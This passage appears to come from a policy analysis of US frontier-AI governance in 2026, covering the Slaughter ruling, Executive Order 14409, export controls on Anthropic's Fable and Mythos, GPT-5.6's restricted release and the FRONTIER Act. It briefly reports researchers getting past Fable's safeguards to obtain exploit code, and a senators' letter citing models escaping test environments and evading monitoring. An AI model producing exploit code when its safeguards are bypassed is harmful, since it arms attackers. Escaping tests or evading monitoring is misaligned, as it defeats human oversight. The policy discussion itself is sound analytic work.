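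The ruling matters more for proposals to create a new agency. Ben Rossen, a former FTC lawyer who now works for OpenAI, wrote that creating a federal body able to assess frontier models and impose binding consequences, free of political influence, had become "a lot harder, if not impossible". Congress could still create the bipartisan, multi-member commission that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed, but the president could fire any member for blocking a favored company's model.

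Congress may have more freedom if the new body only gathers facts. Roberts distinguished suing from investigating and informing, which an agency may do to help Congress. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) reads the opinion as leaving room for agencies in the legislative branch. Congress could, for instance, set up its own laboratory to test frontier models and publish the results. The president could not order the laboratory to withhold its results, though it would have no power to block a model's release. It is less clear whether the laboratory could force a developer to hand over a model.

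### Should the president's appointees decide which models come out?

Some people think political control disqualifies an agency from deciding which AI models companies may release. Officials would have wide discretion, because there are few settled tests of whether a model is safe. Much of the evidence would be technical or secret, so outsiders would struggle to tell an honest judgment from a favor. And each decision could be worth billions of dollars to a company whose executives know the president.

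Georgetown law professor Wilf-Townsend (2026) gives an example of political pressure in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to accept some of the Defense Department's contract terms. The department's head, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for foreign companies, and announced that military contractors could not do business with it. A federal court blocked both moves. Wilf-Townsend also worries that a future administration might do favors for Anthropic or one of its competitors. When a few companies dominate an industry, they can use their wealth to gain political power and use that power to become richer.

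Justice Neil Gorsuch voted with the majority but shared some of this concern. He wrote that a business the White House dislikes might survive an investigation by one agency, but then face a hostile rule from another and then a prosecution. The president now controls all of these agencies, including those that judge cases in-house.

Supporters of presidential control reply that deciding how safe is safe enough is a political choice. If a regulator blocks a model that could help doctors because it could also help hackers, no measurement can settle whether that was the right decision. Voters can punish a president for a bad decision but cannot vote out a commissioner. Roberts wrote that when one person is in charge, people know whom to blame. He also argued that agencies insulated from the president tend to become more obedient to Congress rather than escape politics.

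The old system also didn't reliably put experts in charge. Humphrey was a former congressman with ties to the lumber industry, which an FTC investigation had embarrassed, and Gorsuch thinks he got the job through party loyalty. Neil Chilson, a Republican and former FTC chief technologist, told Axios that restraint by the agency's leaders had kept it bipartisan, but that this had broken down under President Biden. But Tech Policy Press' *The Supreme Court's Decision in Trump v. Slaughter Is Misguided* argues that contested judgments about fairness and the public interest benefit when people with different politics must reach a consensus. An all-Republican or all-Democratic commission loses that benefit.

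Accountability works best when voters can see the decision and its results. They can judge a president on a recession much more easily than on the release of one AI model, particularly if the evidence is classified and the harm comes after the president has left office. A president in a second term also can't run again.

But the case against political control goes too far if it means that no presidential appointee should approve a dangerous product. Of the three safety agencies most often compared with an AI regulator, only the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had for-cause protection. The heads of the FDA and the FAA have none, yet few people conclude that they should not approve drugs or aircraft. The law requires the FDA to decide whether a drug is safe and effective, staff scientists review trial data by known methods, and a company can challenge a refusal. These constraints leave less room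 for favors. AI does not yet have tests as good as clinical trials, so an appointee could help a friend much more easily.

### Safeguards that survive the ruling

Suppose Congress gives an official in the Commerce Department the power to block dangerous models. Government testers find that a new model could help an amateur make a virus, but the model's developer is a friend of the president. The official refuses to approve the model, the president fires her, and her replacement approves it. A month later, the replacement blocks a harmless model from a company the president dislikes.

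Senate confirmation lets senators reject an unqualified or obviously partisan nominee. It would not have saved the first official's job, since the Senate has no vote on removals. Presidents can also often fill a vacancy for months with an acting official.

Courts can protect AI companies from the president better than they can protect the public. If an official blocks a harmless model, the company can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which lets a court set aside an agency's decision that is arbitrary or lacks a reasoned explanation. This is true whether or not the official is protected from removal by the president. But if the official approves a dangerous model from a company the president favors, the company has no reason to sue, and members of the public usually can't sue over a risk that has not yet injured them.

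Congress could partly fill that gap by requiring the agency to publish its testers' findings and explain publicly why an appointee overruled them. The agency would have to keep some details about viruses or hacking secret, but it could still disclose the disagreement. It could also send the full file to the leaders of both parties on the relevant committees within a few days. Congress could then hold hearings or cut the agency's budget, but one chamber could not cancel the approval by its own vote, because the Supreme Court struck down such vetoes in 1983. A Congress controlled by the president's party might also do nothing.

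The Congressional Research Service says Congress could also require a minimum number of commissioners, or more than a bare majority, for a commission to act. If four of five had to agree and no party could hold more than three seats, a president could not get a decision from his own party's members alone. He could still fire the others, but then the commission would be unable to act. That would hold up every new AI model if developers needed a license, but none if they could release models unless the commission objected. This safeguard might not last, since Morgan Lewis, in *US Supreme Court Reshapes Independent Agency Removals, Carves Out Fed* (2026), expects lawsuits against fixed terms and party limits.

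The testers may keep more job protection than their bosses, because the Court did not decide whether a president can directly fire lower-ranking officers or civil servants. But Gorsuch noted that the administration had already moved to reduce protection for tens of thousands of posts it considers policy-related.

Another approach is to have people outside the government do the testing. Freedman (2026), in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn't need one*, proposes separating the measurement of a model's dangers from the decision about what to do. Accredited private organizations would do much of the measuring and report to CAISI, while elected and accountable officials would decide on fines and bans. The president could not fire a private tester for an unwelcome result, and the administration would find it harder to deny that a model could help make a virus if several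 organizations had found that it could. Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this system.

However, the administration could still ignore the result. One reader of Freedman's article asked what would make the administration honor a measurement it disliked. If political appointees controlled accreditation, the administration might also withdraw the tester's accreditation. Wilf-Townsend suggests long contracts and a formal process for ending them, which would slow the president down but not make the testers completely independent.

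Private testers can also become too close to the companies. Wilf-Townsend cites a study by the economist Esther Duflo and others in the Indian state of Gujarat, where auditors whom factories chose and paid systematically underreported pollution. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them fixed fees from a common pool and checked their work, the reports became more accurate and pollution fell. An AI law could copy all three changes. If it let developers choose and pay their own testers, oversight would depend on the industry instead of the president.

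State attorneys general are harder to control from Washington, because no president can dismiss them. Congress could let them enforce a federal AI law, as Blumenthal and Hawley suggested, and give them access to the test results. A state could then sue the developer of the dangerous model for breaking the law's safety rules even if the Commerce Department did nothing. Congress would have to resist pressure to keep states out of AI policy, and attorneys general might interpret the same rule differently.

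### Why a clear statute matters

A president might try to avoid Congress by having an agency stretch an old law. The FTC, for example, could declare it "unfair" to release a frontier model without the commission's approval. Such a rule would probably fail in court. Under the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges would decide for themselves what Congress meant by "unfair". They would also apply the major questions doctrine, the Court's 2022 rule that an agency needs clear permission from Congress for its most far-reaching decisions. A licensing system for AI would very likely count as such a decision, and Congress had no such system in mind when it banned unfair practices in 1938.

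The Regulatory Review's *Independent Agencies Get a Second Opinion* (2026) notes that these doctrines and *Slaughter* have opposing effects. Greater presidential control may make policy swing more between administrations, while the limits on how old statutes can be read make it harder for each new president to change policy alone.

The Court has also limited how agencies punish companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission had accused George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, of misleading investors, and one of its own judges heard the case. The commission fined him and his firm $300,000. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Court held that he had a right to a jury in federal court, because the charge resembled an ordinary fraud claim. An AI agency that accused a developer of lying about a model's safety would probably have to go to court too. It might still be allowed to impose fines in-house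 for breaking a wholly new kind of duty, such as failing to report that a model had escaped its test environment. The Court allowed in-house fines for workplace safety violations in 1977, but *Jarkesy* has made that decision less secure. Congress could avoid the dispute by sending all fines to federal court, though cases would take longer.

All this favors passing a new statute over reading new powers into an old one. Congress could state which models the law covers, what tests they need, and what findings justify holding back a model's release. Clear criteria would make the agency's decisions easier to defend against a developer's challenge and give a president less room to reward friends. A vague grant of power would do neither, and Gorsuch wants the Court to enforce stricter limits on how much lawmaking power Congress can delegate.

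Congress should also think about how it would take back the power to block models. Gorsuch points out that a simple majority can give power to an agency, but a president who wants to keep that power can veto its repeal, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Lawmakers could avoid this by making the power expire after, say, five years. A president who wanted to keep it would then need Congress to renew it.

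## Review of new models by security agencies and the Commerce Department

In 2026, without a new statute, the government began reviewing new AI models before their release. The arrangement grew out of an executive order, an export control letter and private negotiations.

### Section 3 of the June order

In May, the White House was considering a formal review of all new models before they reached the market, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. Some officials wanted only early access, with no power to block a release. President Trump chose the milder option, at least on paper, when he signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2.

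Section 3 gave the Treasury Department, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmark that tests a model's ability to attack and defend computers, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models meet that threshold after consulting CISA, the national cyber director and other officials. Keeping the tests secret keeps developers from training models to pass them.

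The other task was to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer may ask whether a model it is building is covered. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the developer and officials choose together. One partner might be a power company, which could then find and repair flaws in its software before hackers had the same model.

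Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order never defines a trusted partner. The 30 days also end when the partners get the model rather than at public release, and the order doesn't limit how long they may have exclusive access. A developer and the government could agree to keep a model within that small group indefinitely.

Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order cites no specific statute, only the president's general authority under the Constitution and federal law. That authority is enough to make agencies write tests and accept models that companies offer them, but not to make companies offer them. Just Security expects that courts would quickly stop a compulsory permit system with no plausible basis in a statute. The Congressional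 Research Service warned of gaps in coverage if major developers declined to take part. Under section 5(c), the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer whose review lasted 60 days could not sue under it.

### Export controls on Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organizations for use in defending software. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

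On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the letter did not cover.

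Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes the two sides' conflicting accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the vulnerability or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. He said the vulnerability allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and called the controls a last resort. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had revealed only minor, already known flaws. The company argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases.

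Anthropic later tested the claim, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If so, the controls withheld only what hackers could easily get elsewhere. Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching that result, but the Commerce Department's letter contained no technical evidence to the contrary.

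The department relaxed the controls in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On June 30, Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong.

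Lutnick attached conditions to lifting the controls. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for future models. The department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic did not meet these conditions. Separately, Anthropic promised officials expanded early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security. A dispute about one technique thus led to commitments about future models, as an FTC consent order might have done. However, the FTC publishes its complaints and orders, while the public learned of these terms from a letter that reporters had seen.

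### Is using a model an export?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the two legal provisions the letter relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Commerce Department require a license when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Letters to a single company need no public notice or comment. The department had used such letters to stop sales of chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

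It is hard to say whether Anthropic was exporting anything. A model's weights are the billions of numbers it learned in training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. Sending the weights abroad would fit export law fairly well, but a customer in Toronto who asks Fable a question receives only an answer. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department's export bureau said that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export if they received no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered such access.

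Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the department might answer. It could point to distillation, in which a company asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. A foreign competitor could copy some of Fable's abilities this way without seeing the weights. But export rules treat a similar case differently. Giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program doesn't count as exporting its source code, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

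Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's answers, such as information needed to build an attack tool, might be controlled technology. This is a better argument, but it supports controls only on those answers. It would justify cutting off a Canadian who wants help with a contract only if Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers, which was the fact in dispute.

Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible. It seems plausible for controls on the weights but weak for a worldwide ban on using the models. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The department lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never decide whether it had. The 2018 act also exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act. A company therefore can't simply argue that an export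 decision was arbitrary, as it could if another agency had blocked its model.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked it to limit the release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, although neither office has the legal power to forbid a release.

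On June 26, OpenAI launched the model for about 20 partners. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the company had expected to stagger the release but not to need government approval for each customer. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI argued that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them.

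On July 7, the administration gave OpenAI a "green light" for a broad launch, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, and the public got the model two days later. Sam Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). Cabinet secretaries were thus negotiating a product's release with the head of the company that sells it, without a published standard.

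### The August framework and the task force

The agencies reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August, but the White House decided not to publish it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that it does not restrict open models, which anyone can download, after their release. A person familiar with the discussions said that the framework relied on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that China did not care about that.

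A group of senators wrote to the administration on August 4 to ask for a clear public framework, according to Senator Warner's office (2026). The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Senator Gillibrand's office, 2026) argues that an "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" gives businesses more reason to adopt Chinese open models. For example, a hospital that builds its software on an American model has to consider that the federal government might suddenly cut off access to it. The government couldn't do that to a Chinese model running on the hospital's own computers, though such a model may carry other risks.

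President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, a few days after AI executives signed their voluntary safety accord at the White House. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, leads the task force. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and is supposed to consult consumers, religious organizations and infrastructure operators as well as AI companies, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026).

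The table gives the legal basis of each step.

| Step in 2026 | Legal basis | What a company risked by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409, June 2 | The president's power to direct agencies; no specific statute | Nothing under the order |
| Controls on Fable and Mythos, June 12 to 30 | Export Control Reform Act and a rule on military intelligence users; disputed | Civil and criminal penalties |
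| Limits on GPT-5.6, June 26 to July 9 | None; a White House request | No direct penalty, but possibly export controls |
| Voluntary framework, August | Executive Order 14409 | Unknown, because the text is secret |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 4 | The president's power to organize his own officials | Nothing; it can't give companies binding orders |

### Whether this is licensing

Review amounts to de facto licensing if no law requires developers to get approval before releasing a model, but officials sometimes withhold approval and developers wait for it because they can expect officials to penalize them if they don't.

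Adam Conner runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though he concedes that no single step created one. He says the administration decides which standards the models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may have them. In his view, the controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other frontier developer, and OpenAI took note.

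Conservatives have made the same complaint. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called the June order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Lutnick's own wording helps the critics. According to CyberScoop, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

In response, the administration first cites the disclaimer in section 3(c). Sacks said officials did not intend to oversee all new models, and that cutting the review period from 90 days in an earlier draft to 30 would let companies take part without delaying releases. On this view, the June controls were a separate response to a particular danger. Commerce Department spokesman Benno Kass said the department had worked to keep America the global leader in AI "while safeguarding our security", according to Fortune (2026).

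The Fable case gives the administration's position some support. Anthropic launched the model without a license, and it was taken off the market three days later after outsiders found a flaw, which looks more like a product recall than licensing. That explanation doesn't fit GPT-5.6, because OpenAI showed the model to officials, who limited its customers, and the company waited for their approval before selling it to everyone else.

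It is harder to prove that OpenAI complied because of what had happened to Anthropic. OpenAI was already talking to the White House about GPT-5.6 in early June, before Lutnick sent his letter, and it may have wanted good relations for other reasons. But its executives had just seen Anthropic lose its two best models worldwide within hours. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says officials had first tried and failed to get a voluntary pause, so the risk of refusing would have been clear to OpenAI.

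The threat has limits, though. An export letter covers only foreigners, so a developer that could verify nationality might keep serving Americans. Export rules also generally exempt software that is already freely available to the public, so a letter would do little once a developer had published its weights. Chinese companies also don't need Lutnick's approval.

The government's treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI in June and July can therefore fairly be called de facto licensing. It is less certain that the term fits the whole industry, or the period since August, because outsiders can't see how the framework works. The arrangement also falls short of a real license, which has written criteria and which its holder can rely on. Lutnick may take back Anthropic's approval. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the arrangement an "opaque, almost vibes-based system",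 PYMNTS reports.

Conner worries most about favoritism. He imagines an administration secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not its Democratic counterpart, or holding back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. The evidence of bias in the government's actual treatment of Anthropic is mixed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who was already fighting the company in court, celebrated the controls, and officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar capabilities. Two weeks later, however, the administration did restrict OpenAI's. In both cases it made a request first and, as far as is known, used its legal powers only against the company that refused.

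Even the critics want the government to have some power to act. Conner accepts that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic said on the day it received the letter that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent statutory process. They mainly object that no law sets out when officials may use the power or how a company can challenge them.

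### What security agencies can judge

The NSA is a good judge of how dangerous a model's hacking skills are because it has experience breaking into computers and access to classified intelligence. If a model found a flaw in an industrial control system, for example, the NSA might know that a hostile government was looking for such a flaw, something a civilian regulator might not know.

Security officials can also move quickly. The FTC took about a year to study AI partnerships, but the Commerce Department cut off Fable within three days of its release. That speed would have been very valuable if the danger had been as great as Sacks believed.

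But the Fable decision also shows that a fast order may involve little checking. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export bureau, told a House committee that the decision had gone through no interagency review and that none was required, S&P Global (2026) reports. The government therefore took its strongest action against a model in 2026 without a formal process for consulting the NSA, whose judgment the president had made central to his policy ten days earlier. Officials might have learned from an hour with Haiku 4.5 whether Fable gave hackers anything they didn't already have.

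The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It wants some software flaws repaired and others left open so that it can spy through them. In 2017, hackers published an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Windows. The agency had reportedly used the flaw for years before telling Microsoft about it. Other hackers then used the tool in the WannaCry attack, which forced British hospitals to turn patients away. An agency with early access to the models best at finding flaws will be tempted more often to keep flaws secret. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive details of many models could also become targets.

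The benchmark in section 3 covers only cyber capabilities, so it would not detect a chatbot that encourages a teenager's delusions or a model that helps an amateur make a virus. CAISI does test for biological and chemical dangers, but under separate voluntary agreements. The 30-day early access period applies only to models that a developer plans to release, so a company could use a dangerous model internally without triggering it.

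Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to correct mistakes. In *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare, Conner (2026) asked which models the framework covers, who has access to the text, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters in practice because the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before the June launch.

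The government could make much of this public without revealing the tests. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the benchmarks classified but publishing a threshold of computing power or capability, so that developers would know whether they faced a review. Officials could also publish the reasons for a decision with the technical details removed. A company could then challenge those reasons, and its competitors could learn what to avoid.

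The government has become more secretive. In *Khanna Letter to Commerce on CAISI*, Representative Ro Khanna (2026) complained in August that CAISI was no longer publishing its test results. The letter also cites a July evaluation by CAISI and the British institute of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. A business deciding whether to install Kimi K3 could use that information but not a classified score.

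On October 13, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Clayton and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to ask for a broader approach. They wrote that companies and researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents in which models had escaped their test environments, evaded monitoring or taken other unexpected actions, according to the excerpt in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. A benchmark of hacking skill measures what a model can do when asked, so it would not necessarily predict such behavior.

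Cantwell and Rounds want NIST to develop safety standards faster and CAISI to have the money and experts to keep up. They also want the center, the Energy Department and the national laboratories to be able to test models independently, with additional testing by qualified private testers. Their proposal would have civilians make more of the technical judgments and would cover more kinds of danger than the June order does. But testing would still depend on developers' willingness to hand over their models.

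## How the bills of 2026 divide the work between agencies

Several bills of 2026 would replace the current voluntary cooperation with legal duties. None whose design is known gives the whole job to one agency. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July, shows most clearly how Congress might divide the work. Under the text published by Trahan's office, a new official in the Commerce Department would write the rules, and private assessors would check the largest developers. The commerce secretary could suspend a dangerous model. The attorney general would take violators to court, and the FTC would have no role.

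### Which developers the FRONTIER Act covers

The bill defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Any company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. The bill places more duties on richer developers, based on their revenue and spending, including that of their affiliates, over the previous 36 months.

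| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire a yearly auditor and register |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed assessor |

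A company must pass both the revenue test and the spending test to enter a higher tier. A start-up that had spent $9 billion on research but sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier and would need neither a framework nor an audit, however capable its model was.

The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds by rule but could not lower them. If developers learned to build a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, the bill would not cover it until Congress amended the text.

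The bill covers only catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model helping with a weapon, evading human control, or carrying out a cyberattack or an act like murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. The bill leaves cases such as a chatbot encouraging one teenager's delusions to consumer law.

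### Rules, audits and private assessors

The new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days to write the main rules. Some of these rules would set the minimum contents of a frontier AI framework, a company's written plan for managing catastrophic risk. The plan must explain which capabilities the company treats as dangerous, how it tests for them, how it protects its models from theft, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally. The company chooses its own danger thresholds, although the Under Secretary's rules might narrow that choice.

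Once a year, an outside auditor would check whether the company had followed its plan. The company could pay the auditor, but neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee couldn't depend on the findings. The audit would give the public a reason to believe the company's promises, but it couldn't show that the promises were good enough, because a company that promised very little could pass every year.

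The bill therefore also requires very large developers to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private assessor with a government license that would judge whether the developer's plan and safeguards are adequate. A developer meets the legal standard if its safeguards ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. This sensibly allows more risk from a very useful model than from a trivial one, but two competent assessors could easily reach opposite answers about the same model.

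The IVO would report at least every six months, sending its findings to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the IVO would have another seven days to judge whether that is enough. If new evidence undermined its findings, the IVO would have seven days to send a supplementary report. These rules would also apply to models that a company uses only internally, which a release license would not cover.

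Developers would choose and hire their own IVOs, the same arrangement under which auditors in Gujarat underreported factory pollution. The bill offers some protection by requiring the Under Secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest and to revoke an IVO's license if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately safe. But IVOs would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Only the Under Secretary could penalize an IVO for carelessness.

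King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that this system keeps oversight flexible. Congress would not have to write technical standards that might soon be outdated, because each IVO would propose its own methods and have to keep them current. This is a good answer to the worry that nobody yet knows which tests the law should require.

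It assumes, however, that competent IVOs will exist. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, thinks they don't yet. Its paper *The path for federal frontier AI governance* argues that the government must do the checking at first and hand it over gradually if a healthy private market develops. The bill's timetable supports this concern. Very large developers would have to hire an IVO within a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with room for a client. If she licensed one on the day her rules were due, the deadline would fall about 18 months after the bill became law. If no organization qualified, the duty would never begin. Because the market's development is uncertain, the bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, report on it every year.

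Government scientists would not get a right to test the models themselves, so CAISI would still need developers' consent. The Under Secretary could read an IVO's full report and supporting material, and could order another assessment to check the results, but an IVO would carry out that assessment too.

### Suspending a dangerous model

A developer would have 72 hours to tell the Under Secretary once it had good reason to believe that a critical safety incident had occurred, such as the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control. An IVO would also have 72 hours to alert the commerce secretary after concluding that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could then issue an emergency order to temporarily suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use.

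Suppose an IVO decides on March 1 that a very large developer's model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and that its safeguards don't work. The IVO alerts the secretary by March 4, and the secretary issues a provisional order on March 5. Normally the developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the secretary may skip this step if the danger is too imminent.

The developer has until March 15 to request a hearing inside the department. If it asks on the last day, the secretary has until April 14 to hold the hearing and decide, and must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The provisional order expires after 45 days, on April 19. To keep the restriction in place, the secretary must issue a final order before then, with a written finding that sets out the facts. A final order issued on April 18 would last 90 days, until July 17. The secretary may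 renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but only with a new finding based on the facts at the time.

A court could not review the provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one, unless the developer argued that the law itself was unconstitutional. After the final order, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a schedule within 10 days. The order would stay in force unless the court decided otherwise. The judge could set it aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but not merely because she would have weighed the risk differently.

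The Commerce Department's controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models lasted 18 days in June. Under this bill, similar restrictions could have begun and ended before any judge reviewed them. Anthropic would still have been better off in other ways, because the secretary would have had to describe the dangerous conduct, state what would end the restrictions and give Anthropic his evidence at a hearing. Congress would have received a copy of the order within three days.

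The order would also apply to modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone knowingly working with them, but not a stranger who had already downloaded the model. The power is therefore much weaker against open models once they are public.

### The exclusivity clause

The FRONTIER Act would make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If an agency tried to do so another way, a developer could ask the court to stop it. A later law could create an exception only by referring expressly to this section of the act.

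This would settle which agency leads, at least in an emergency. The FTC could not restrict a model on this ground by calling its release unfair, nor could the Justice Department do so under a general law or the Commerce Department through an export letter. A White House request that a company delay a release might also violate the clause, since it covers any action with the purpose or effect of limiting a model. But a company that wanted to stay on good terms with the president probably wouldn't sue.

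Officials would have some room to avoid the clause. They could still send an export letter if their stated reason was a foreign army's access to the model, or a danger that was serious but not imminent. A judge would then have to decide whether catastrophic risk was really a substantial part of the reason.

The greater problem is when the secretary should act but doesn't. He must consult the Under Secretary, who would know far more about the model, but he doesn't need her agreement. He also doesn't have to explain why he ignored an IVO's warning, and the bill requires him to tell Congress only about the orders he issues. A secretary who wanted to protect a friend of the president could choose not to act, and the exclusivity clause would stop other federal agencies from acting instead. State attorneys general who joined the reporting system could still receive the warning, so officials outside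 the administration would know about it.

### What a violation would cost

A developer that broke the rules on frameworks, reports, audits or IVOs would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately. Violating an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day. The maximum for a 30-day violation would be

- 30 × $1 million = $30 million for breaking an ordinary rule, and
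- 30 × $10 million = $300 million for defying an emergency order.

A very large developer has spent at least $10 billion on AI over 36 months. The $30 million fine is 0.3% of $10 billion, and the $300 million fine is 3%. Comparing the fines with a month's spending is perhaps more useful. A company that spends $10 billion in 36 months spends about $9.1 million a day, or $274 million in 30 days. The smaller fine would add about 11% to its costs for the month, and the larger one would more than double them.

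The fine for defying an emergency order should therefore concern a company, especially since willful violators could also go to prison for up to 10 years. The ordinary fine is a much weaker deterrent. A company at the bottom of the top tier takes in about $4.6 million a day. If refusing an IVO access to its records let it start selling a new model a month earlier, and the model earned more than $1 million a day after costs, the company would profit even after paying the fine. The fine would deter companies well above the threshold even less.

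A company could owe more than this calculation shows, because if it broke several rules at once it could face several fines a day. The attorney general could also ask a judge to order the company to comply, and it would be in contempt of court if it ignored the order.

The Commerce Department could not impose these fines itself. The attorney general would have to sue, which avoids the dispute over in-house penalties that followed *SEC v. Jarkesy*. The Justice Department would thus have an important part in overseeing AI, but as the enforcer of rules that others write. It would also gain the clear statutory duties that prosecutors now lack when a developer is reckless but has committed no crime.

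State attorneys general who joined the system could sue over the ordinary rules, but not over emergency orders. If the federal attorney general then sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to pause during the federal case. This would prevent a company from having to fight the same case twice, but it would let an administration take a case away from a state and settle it cheaply.

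### From CAISI to an Office of AI Security

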